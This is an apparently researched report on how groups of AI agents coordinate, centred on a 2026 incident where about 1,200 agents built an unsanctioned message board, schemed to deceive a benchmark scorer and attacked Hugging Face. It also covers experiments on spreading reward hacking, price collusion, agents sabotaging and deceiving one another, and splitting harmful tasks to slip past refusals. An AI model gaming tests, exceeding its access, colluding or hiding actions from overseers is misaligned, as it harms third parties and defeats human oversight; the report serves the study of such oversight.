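These comparisons measure success, mistakes and prices, not how agents divide the work. Grabner (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM coordination in a Pokémon 2v2 environment*, describes a design that researchers could adapt to study that division. In three versions, two agents each control one fighter on the same side of a battle, and they can talk freely, send one message each or not talk at all. In a fourth, one model controls both fighters. Comparing free talk with no talk shows the effect of messages, and comparing no talk with the single model shows the loss in performance from splitting control.

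Anthropic's search for security flaws would suit such a test. Researchers could give one group of 45 agents a forum and another group none, let both search wherever they liked, and give both the same number of tokens. They could then sort each agent's actions by kind of search and compare the two groups' JSD. A higher score in the group with the forum would be direct evidence that communication makes agents specialize. If the scores were about the same, the specialties probably came from each agent building on its own earlier work.

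## How a collective comes to pursue a goal nobody gave it

In most experiments with groups of agents, the researchers choose the goal and watch how the agents divide the work. In the message board incident of July 2026, the OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation each had its own task, but they settled on an aim that no person had given them and divided the work of pursuing it. A *collective goal* is an aim like this, which explains what a group does although nobody gave it to any member.

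### The message board incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and transcripts. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI, and OpenAI let them investigate on its premises for six days.

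Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the data. On July 8, an agent with one of these tasks left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

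Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and it led them to believe the scorer would also check how they got the answer. Deceiving the scorer became their shared aim. OpenAI was not using this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder. The newcomer had a much larger budget, so the founder shared its notes and let the newcomer take over the research. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work to other agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked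 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. It led much of the work but did not command the group, since most assignments came from other agents.

An agent had to risk failing its own task to answer some questions about the scorer. The coordinator told several long-running agents to recruit volunteers from among those whose budgets had nearly run out. Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent tried to put off a promised experiment for two hours, another told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent seems to have gone ahead. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one of these kinds of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high.

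The agents also developed rules for shared work. They could ask others to wait, veto a plan, or claim ownership of a shared resource. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection, and took over. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules sometimes failed, as when one agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead.

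The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this research. The agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. The board's founder asked for help with the search on July 9, and another agent took up the request the next day. When that agent gained access to private data on July 11, hundreds of others dropped their work to join in. About 700 took part in all, including over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack. New coordinators assigned agents to separate parts of the attack, which the agents called "lanes". The attack faded after a large share of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down.

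### What the shared aim depended on

The agents had a common obstacle. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to look for help. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join, since they kept trying long after ordinary approaches had failed.

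An easy-to-use communication channel turned the agents' many separate attempts to cheat into one shared project. An agent that learned something about the scorer at the end of its run could leave the finding for others, which it otherwise would have had no way to use.

The agents had made this channel themselves, and they had done so before. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a training run in May in which an agent could not get a file it needed and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system that stored the agents' messages, which erased all the messages. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day. Removing the channel did little good while the agents still had impossible tasks and a habit of looking for help.

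That habit may have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents when they have an official tool for it, and believes they carried the behaviour over to situations without the tool. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits the explanation, but it comes from a single run, and OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a model without that training.

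The agents were also too ready to accept instructions from one another. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization, though the sender had no more authority than it did. Some agents refused to take part, one because the attack was "clearly unethical". Many more noticed the problem and carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

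This behavior depended on how the model was set up. OpenAI later measured how often its models broke into surrounding systems during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, even though the test still included the impossible tasks.

### Whether specialization came first

The order of events suggests the shared aim led to specialization. Agents were discussing how to deceive the scorer from the start, when the board consisted mostly of questions and requests for help. The coordinator that organized the research arrived about ten hours later. The lanes in the attack on Hugging Face came even later, after agents had already decided the company might have useful information.

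The specialization was also mild. Nearly all the agents had the same weights, so they differed mainly in their budgets and in what they had already seen. An agent with a large budget could coordinate or recruit, while one that was near the end of its budget, or believed it had already spoiled its chances with the scorer, was a better candidate for a risky experiment. The agents were generalists whose roles depended on their circumstances, and they could change roles within minutes, as hundreds did on July 11.

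Once the agents had roles, their work drifted further from what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might help the group. One of them noticed the change: "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary." An agent that accepts an assignment does not have to work out whether it serves the agent's original task. The division of labour probably made the shared aim more ambitious, but nobody ran the same agents without roles for comparison.

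### Cheating among agents with the same job

A bad habit can spread even through a group with no division of labour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions before each experiment. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

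Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests. One test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. The faulty test put every agent in much the same position as an ExploitGym agent with an impossible task. In the team experiments, agents could also read the code their teammates had submitted, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

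The table gives results from three of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it.

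Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents treat acceptance of a cheat as permission. When lone agents were told in one added sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty record and no such sentence. The second is that agents learn from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Both seem to be at work. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission had an effect, but most agents still copied.

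Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But in networks working on a different problem, no agent copied the planted cheat in any round. How far cheating spreads must therefore depend heavily on the task, but two tasks are too few to determine what makes the difference.

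Agents can also use the same channel to warn each other. Each network contained 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. In smaller teams, timing mattered a great deal, with 20% of agents cheating after a warning about an unlabelled cheat and 82% after the same warning about a cheat the system had already accepted.

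Models differed as well. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so not all Claude models resist copying cheats.

The habit of cheating also persisted more within a single agent than it spread through notes. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

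All of Vaid's agents did the same job, so specialization played no part. Cheating spread among them, but each agent cheated to pass its own test and didn't need the others' help. The agents on the message board did more than spread a behavior, and it is less obvious whether their goals can be described one agent at a time.

### When a group has a goal of its own

Philosophers have studied the same question for firms, courts and states. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defines an intentional agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Some organized groups seem to fit this definition. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behavior by treating it as one agent that seeks profit. List argues that if an explanation requires a goal, there is a provisional reason to think the goal is real.

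Cooperation alone does not meet this standard. List holds that when workers strike or villagers build something for common use, the agents are still the individual people, even though they share an intention and produce a result together.

A voting problem shows why a group's view might not be the sum of its members' views. Suppose three agents must decide whether a company should switch to its new billing software. The company should switch only if the tax rules are correct and the customer data are complete.

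| | Are the tax rules correct? | Are the data complete? | Should the company switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each agent is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a legal example of the reverse case. A defendant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One of three judges accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority therefore rejects each ground, yet a majority also favours a retrial.

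To be consistent, the group has to overrule a majority on at least one question. If the three agents vote only on the two conditions and the decision follows from those votes, the company switches, although two of the three agents think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgment on a question can depend on what its members think about many other questions as well as that one. A supervisor who asked each agent whether to switch would hear "no" from two of them and wrongly expect the company to keep the old software. To predict the decision, the supervisor also needs to know the voting procedure and the agents' views on the two conditions.

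Not everyone accepts that such a group is an agent. Moen agrees that adding up members' judgments can produce inconsistent results, but disputes that a group agent is needed to explain what groups do. In the billing example, the three agents' opinions and the voting rule fully explain the decision. Calling the group an agent makes the explanation shorter, but the two sides disagree about whether it adds anything else.

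### Many agents with the same goal

The simplest explanation for the message board is that many agents each had the same goal. If a shop's card reader breaks and forty customers walk to the nearest cash machine, each customer's need for cash explains the movement, without assuming that the group has a goal of its own. Copies of one model are even more likely than people to react alike to the same situation.

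Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason. The table leaves out one technical motive.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Access and resources that might be useful to many agents | 66 |
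| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. If the labels are roughly right, nearly every agent sought something that could help it pass its own test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others, which supports the simple account.

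The volunteers are harder to explain by self-interest. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. The group can expect two more passes from the others and 0.05 fewer from the volunteer. The volunteer gets nothing in return, so an agent that aimed only to pass its own task would refuse, however small its chance. The recruiters' appeals to the good of hundreds worked only because the agents gave some weight to the others' success.

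But that weight can also belong to each agent separately. If OpenAI trained its models to help other agents, then that willingness and a shared obstacle explain why agents volunteered, without a group goal. By Moen's reasoning, there would be no need to posit a separate collective mind here.

The case for a collective goal would be stronger if the group did things that its members' own aims did not explain. One sign would be an aim that survives a complete change of members. The founder's handover to its successor was a small step towards this, and the founder passed on its false belief about the scorer, which then guided the successor's assignments. Another sign would be a procedure that leads the group to act against the judgment of most of its members, as in the billing vote. The agents' vetoes and requests to wait came closest to such a procedure, but agents ignored them at will. One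 group complained on the board that others had disregarded its requests to pause and were blocking its work. These agents were far from forming the larger mind that Millidge imagines AI minds could join to create.

These accounts have different implications for oversight. If nearly every agent had the goal, a supervisor could have discovered it by reading the reasoning of almost any agent that took part, whatever its specialty. In this incident, specialization did not hide the collective goal. A goal that existed only in how the agents' work fitted together would be much harder to find.

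### Keeping prices high together

Groups can also produce results that look planned when every member is following its instructions. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product. Each paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximize its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, each seller has a reason to undercut the others, and the price should fall almost to cost.

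With a private channel, the agents soon colluded. In the first round, one suggested that they avoid a price war and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". By the third, they had agreed on minimum prices. The division of labour was part of the plan to keep prices up, since sellers that serve different customers have less reason to compete.

The agents matched one another's public prices to the penny without communicating directly. Public prices are enough for this kind of coordination because a seller that expects its rival to match a price cut has nothing to gain from making one. Suppose two sellers buy at $10, sell at $15 and share 100 customers equally, so that each earns $250. If one cuts its price to $14.99 and the other doesn't respond, it wins every customer and earns $499. But if the other sees the cut and matches it before anyone buys, they still have 50 customers each and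 earn $249.50 apiece.

Nobody told the agents to keep prices high as a group, but each was told to maximize profit, which explains why they did. Blocking private messages was no remedy, because the agents could collude using information that customers also needed. Someone reading each agent's instructions would have found nothing wrong.

Groups of agents sometimes produce results that serve nobody's goal. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests as often as 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. It would make no sense to call this the group's goal. In repeated rounds of a game that rewards mutual cooperation, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another but still all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the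 same time, which lowered everyone's score.

### Conflicting instructions

The agents on the message board could help one another because their aims were compatible. In another experiment, Anthropic gave incompatible instructions to three copies of the same model. It was as if three managers at the billing company had each told an agent to convert the same software, but into three different languages. At first, the agents did not know about one another. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

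Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out, and disguised what they were doing. They had identical weights but different instructions, so they did not share a goal.

In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent shut the others out by force or the conflict never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in many of them one agent locked out the others before reversing this and negotiating. The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following instructions too. They could tell one another so by leaving notes in the shared files. The older models could also do this but mostly did not.

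In many of these truces, the agents apologized, removed the harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they settled the matter themselves by agreeing to a contest in which the best-performing language would keep the software. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up on what their users had asked for.

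No user had asked for a contest or approved its rules. The three agents had created a procedure that could overrule two of them. This is closer to List and Pettit's idea of a group agent than anything the 1,200 agents on the message board did, even though all three were doing the same kind of job. Anthropic counts a run as a truce whenever all the agents accept the outcome, so the 98% includes both runs that ended this way and runs in which the agents left the decision to a person.

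## Whether narrow agents are easier to check

The three agents in Anthropic's experiment could lock one another out because they all controlled the same software. A developer can prevent this by giving each agent a narrower job and only the access that job requires. Some researchers therefore expect specialization to make AI systems easier to oversee. Their case is strong for individual agents, but agents that are each safe alone may be unsafe as a group.

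### The case for narrow agents

A narrow agent has fewer behaviours to test. Suppose the billing company's tax agent accepts only a state, a product category and a price, and returns only an amount of tax. With 50 states and 20 categories, the company can test all 1,000 combinations at several prices each. A generalist that also reads e-mail and edits the database may get the same requests in the middle of other work, any of which might affect its answer.

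Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, based a picture of advanced AI on this advantage. He argued that a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, could do everything a single self-improving general agent could, including develop new services. Many discussions of AI risk at the time assumed such an agent. Developers could test each service separately and reuse the reliable ones. The tests would also be easier to trust than tests of an agent with broad goals of its own, which might have a reason to deceive its testers.

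Drexler expected efficiency to keep the services narrow, because abilities that a system does not need cost money. An efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, just as a bus will never set a land speed record. A supervisor could also learn a lot from which services a system uses. A system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it also used one for making neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how the services worked inside.

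The translation example no longer fits most AI agents, which are usually general models given a narrow role. They keep their other abilities, so the limits on what they can do have to come from their tools and permissions.

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend setting such limits deliberately. They point out that a narrow agent can be very capable, as a calculator is at arithmetic. In the systems they propose, each agent accepts and returns only certain kinds of information, uses only permitted tools and data, and records its work. No agent should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at once, since a malicious page could trick it into sending the data to a stranger.

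Each hand-off between specialized agents gives a supervisor a chance to inspect, record or stop the work. A company can replace a faulty tax agent without retraining the others, and regulators could set safety standards for individual parts, as they do in aerospace and medicine. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a growing practice in which one agent makes a plan and another, with stricter permissions, carries it out. A person can approve risky steps before the second agent takes them, and the stricter permissions limit the damage from its mistakes.

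Hyland and colleagues accept that bounded agents provide less general ability for the same amount of computing. Some work, such as open-ended research, may be hard to divide, and overspecialized agents can fail when conditions change. They argue for research on bounded agents but do not measure how much safety a developer gains by giving up general ability.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Suppose a shop has three agents. One gives the name for a customer number, another lists the purchases made under each number, and the third looks up health conditions in insurance claims. An outsider learns from the first two that a customer called John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit. The third reports no claim for a heart condition. The outsider can now infer that John is worried about an undiagnosed heart problem, even though no agent released anything sensitive by itself.

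The example comes from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), which tested AI agents in 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive fact to protect and some with a harmless, useful one to provide. The model asking the questions had a correct plan of what to ask each agent, so the results are close to a worst case.

| What the answering agents did | Sensitive requests refused | Harmless tasks completed |
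|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step about each request | 31–39% with two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Also tried to work out what the questioner was after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Shared their records of questions and answers, and let any agent veto a reply | 86–90% | 66–70% |

In the last row, communication between agents made the system safer, and the system lost less useful work than in the middle row. But communication also made the agents less narrow, since each knew what the others had released.

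A single agent with all three sets of records would at least have had the facts to notice the danger. In this example, the problem comes from how the shop divided the information as well as from the number of agents. But anyone who tricked the single agent could get everything it had access to.

Narrow jobs can also keep an agent from recognizing that it is helping with something harmful. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when they received the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and used a separate session for each, the models refused only 6% to 17%. An agent's willingness to refuse works as a safeguard only if the agent can tell what its work is for. The experiment is some of the most direct evidence that narrow work can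 be harder to police.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and anyone with both u₁ and u₂ can reach it. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. Testing each agent alone, however thoroughly, will never reveal this because f requires both abilities. If u₁ were enough by itself, testing the first agent would reveal the danger.

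Computer security researchers knew of similar problems long before AI agents. McCullough, cited by Franco and Gershenson, proved that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs that used several software tools included a step that depended on two or more other steps together. This shows that abilities often combine this way, but not how often the result is dangerous.

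### Chains, reviewers and teams

If each hand-off succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, ten in a row succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A hundred in a row succeed about 37% of the time. A generalist that does the whole job avoids these failures, though small errors can also build up when it works on a long task.

Inspecting the hand-offs can recover most of the reliability they lose. If inspection catches and repairs nine out of ten failures, it raises the success rate of each hand-off from 99% to 99.9%, and a hundred in a row all succeed about 90% of the time. More hand-offs therefore help a supervisor only if the inspections are good enough.

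Agents' failures are often correlated because many agents share the same weights. This can make a chain of agents more reliable. Suppose 1% of jobs contain an instruction that every copy of a model misreads, and the copies otherwise make no mistakes. Each hand-off succeeds 99% of the time, and so does a chain of a hundred, because the failures all occur in the same jobs.

Shared weights are a disadvantage for reviewers. Three independent reviewers that each miss 10% of errors will all miss the same error only one time in a thousand, whereas three copies with identical blind spots will all miss one error in ten. Developers can reduce the overlap by using different models, but specialists fine-tuned from the same general model may still share some of its weaknesses.

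Messages also make agents' failures less independent. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that tested its agents only in isolation would have missed most of the cheating.

Drexler recognized that checks require diversity, and listed conditions that make it harder for AI systems to collude: there are many of them, they have different histories and objectives, and each receives only the information it needs for one task and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Collusion is also fragile if any single critic can expose it. Some components, such as a fixed translation program, cannot collude at all because they cannot negotiate with other programs or change their behaviour to suit them.

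The agents in the message board incident met few of these conditions, since nearly all ran on one model, could read one another's earlier messages and did not need every agent to take part. Drexler's safest components cannot hold a conversation, so his reassuring conclusions about collusion apply less well to agents that talk freely and adapt to one another. He also warned that combinations of services could behave in unintended ways, including acting like a single agent, and expected some services to routinely interact in harmful ways.

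Testing combinations of agents directly soon becomes a lot of work. Twenty specialists can form 1,140 different teams of three, and more than a million teams of two or more. If the twenty agents are instead identical generalists with the same tools and context, all teams of three are alike, so a company can test one and learn about the rest. Specialization therefore makes each agent easier to test but increases the number of different teams.

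Even testing every trio might not be enough. Suppose a forbidden result requires ten abilities, and each of the twenty specialists has one, so that two specialists share each ability. No team of nine or fewer could produce it, so tests of all 1,140 trios would find nothing. But 1,024 of the possible teams of ten would have all ten abilities.

If a company can write down which abilities combine to produce which others, software can check a proposed team quickly by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Spera suggests listing all the smallest dangerous combinations once and comparing every later team with the list. Software can recognize a smallest dangerous combination by running the quick check on the whole combination and again with each ability left out, though the paper mistakenly describes this step as computationally hard. Listing all of them, however, can take very long because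 there may be so many. The method also misses any danger that the company has not put into its rules.

### Tests that work for more than one team

A large number of possible teams is less of a problem if the company can use the same tests for all of them. This is the condition behind the claim in *The Headless Firm* that AI agents could make coordination cost grow more slowly than the complexity of the system. For a job that involves k agents, the paper gives the cost of checking as

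cost = b · k^γ + d · q · k²

The first part is the cost of checking each agent's own work. If the company can reuse its tests, γ is less than 1 and this cost grows more slowly than the number of agents. The second part is the cost of checking that the agents' results agree. It depends on q, how closely the results have to match, and grows with the square of k because the company may have to compare every pair. The constants b and d set the scale. In the table, both are 1 and γ is 0.5.

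| Agents in the job | Cost if results need not match (q = 0) | Cost if some must match (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,010 |

Even when little agreement is needed, checking for it makes up most of the work of checking a large job. The squared term is a worst case, in which a company checks every pair. It could reduce this work by checking only a sample of pairs, though it might then miss some conflicts.

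The paper predicts that large groups of specialists will work well where agents mostly read data or make changes that people can undo, but not in core financial ledgers or safety-critical control systems. Billing software is close to a ledger. Suppose a customer buys three items at $1.10 each, with 7% sales tax. If the tax agent rounds the tax on each item, the tax comes to 24 cents. If the invoice agent calculates tax on the whole purchase, it gets 23 cents. Each agent can pass its own tests, and the company finds the conflict only by comparing the agents' results.

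No one has yet tested the predictions on a large scale. The paper's two authors founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents in businesses, so they have an interest in such systems being practical.

### Overseeing the network

Tests of individual agents can miss useful abilities as well as dangerous ones. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this a "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the report. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

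Their argument relies partly on the lower cost of specialists and partly on gaps in what individual models could do in 2025. The second part weakens as single models improve, because if one model can write the whole report, the group no longer has an ability that its members lack.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that a network could become generally capable without anyone noticing. The change could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator without changing any of the specialists. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

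They propose four layers of protection:

- rules for how agents may interact, including verified identities and automatic pauses when activity rises suddenly
- minimum safety standards for each agent
- monitoring of the whole network by people and software
- outside regulation, including legal liability and insurance

The layers work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Yet Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in the possibility that agents are copies of one model, because copies may have fewer conflicts with each other. If the monitoring software runs on that model too, a message that deceives the agents may also deceive their monitor. People could check the agents more independently, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might give people more decisions than they can review.

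Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate messages and transactions more easily than the inner workings of a model. This holds only for interactions that go through channels people control. OpenAI's agents created their message board outside any official channel, so rules for official messages would not have covered it.

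### Interfaces, permissions and membership

Narrowness is most useful for oversight if agents can exchange only certain kinds of information. A tax agent that can return only an amount cannot recruit other agents or talk them into an attack. Its test results also remain valid when it joins another team, as long as the new team sends it the same kinds of request. Limiting which agents can communicate also helps. If each of twenty agents can pass work only to the next in line, a supervisor has 19 links to inspect, instead of the 190 there would be if every pair could communicate.

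Tomašev and colleagues would also divide the network into compartments. An agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call one that reads private data. This deliberately gives up some of the cheap communication that makes specialists attractive. Companies may be reluctant to do this because agents with strict safety checks can be slower and more expensive than competing agents.

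Limited permissions matter most when agents can write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson imagine an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, starts a dangerous one. To know whether the agent is safe, a supervisor has to know whether the first program will finish. No procedure can determine this for every program, because the halting problem is undecidable. If memory and running time are limited, a supervisor can always find the answer in principle, but doing so can take impractically long. An agent that can only look up tax rates does not raise this problem, but a general agent told to work only on taxes still does if it can run any program.

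The shop with three agents can protect John better with a rule that nobody who has received a customer's purchases may also receive that customer's name. Setting permissions one agent at a time is not enough to enforce this rule, because the shop has to track what each person has received from all the agents together.

Coordinators need limits too. Hyland and colleagues warn that a coordinator with access to everything would bring back the single powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid. They suggest using coordinators that are only allowed to assign work, or several that check one another. A coordinator with less information may be worse at noticing when two agents' results conflict, so the company would need another way to find these conflicts.

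Tests of a team are useful only while its membership stays the same. Replacing one of twenty specialists changes 171 of the 1,140 possible trios, and adding a twenty-first creates 190 new ones. If a coordinator creates new specialists for every job, few of a company's test results may still apply. A coordinator that chooses from a fixed list of tested teams can keep using the old results, but if all the agents run on the same model, an update to that model changes every team at once.

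## What it takes to read the communication between agents

Tests of a team go out of date when its members change, so a company also needs to be able to read what its agents tell one another. This gets harder as the agents write more and their vocabulary drifts from ordinary language. Researchers have also built agents that communicate without words.

### Channels and messages

A group of n agents can form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,200 agents can form 719,400. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

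A coordinator reduces the number of channels. If one of the billing company's twenty agents coordinates the rest, and they talk only to it, there are 19 channels, the same number as when each agent passes work to the next in line. But suppose the database agent discovers that some prices already include tax. It has to tell the coordinator, which has to tell the tax agent. The supervisor now has two messages to read instead of one, and has to check whether the coordinator left anything out.

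A shared forum puts all the messages in one place, but any agent may read any of them. In the message board incident, about 1,200 agents posted roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files. If each message had reached only one agent, the messages could have connected at most 9% of the possible pairs of agents. Since every other agent could read each message, there were about 75 million possible cases of one agent influencing another. Finding out which of these happened requires reading the agents' transcripts as well as the board.

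The volume was a problem for the agents too. On July 9, one agent set up a mailbox for its own messages, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the length of the main list, so it created an inbox and told the others how to use it. The idea spread, and by the end of July 13 the agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. Mailboxes also help a supervisor by showing whom a message was meant for.

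### What one investigation took

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues gives rare figures for the time and money needed to read a large group's communication. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. They had about 1.2 million entries from the board and 1,300 transcripts, so the credits came to about $300 per transcript.

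About 87% of the entries were pieces of roughly 6,000 files, which the agents had split up to fit on the board. The investigators managed to decode about three quarters of the files and ran or inspected far fewer.

At ten seconds each, the 63,000 ordinary messages would have taken 175 hours to read, or a little over seven working days for three people. The transcripts would have taken far longer, because many contained several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

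The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted a harmful code change under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

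The analysts searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior and produced well over a thousand pages of their own. The investigators did not have time to use much of what the analysts found about joint projects or team structures, even though these were two of the searches most relevant to how the group worked as a whole.

About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model as the AI analysts. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the analysts lying, but could not rule it out. They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had.

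Even the order of events took work to establish. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, then estimated the times in between. They tested this method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

To estimate how much of the board's activity was missing from their transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the source of each. It found the exact action that posted 93 of them, and they think it identified the right agent for another six, which left one untraced. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this, because if other agents had posted 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include at most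 one of those only about 4% of the time.

Parts of many transcripts were missing, however, and the investigators estimate that they had only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through the same storage system. The agents also exchanged a small amount of information elsewhere.

Records that cover 90% of the agents' actions are enough to describe the main events but may not be enough to explain a particular decision. If an explanation depends on five actions, and each has a 90% chance of being recorded, the records will include all five only 59% of the time.

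The agents had also altered some of the records, which the investigators learned only on their third visit. All the alterations they found were small tests, but more extensive ones could have been harder to detect.

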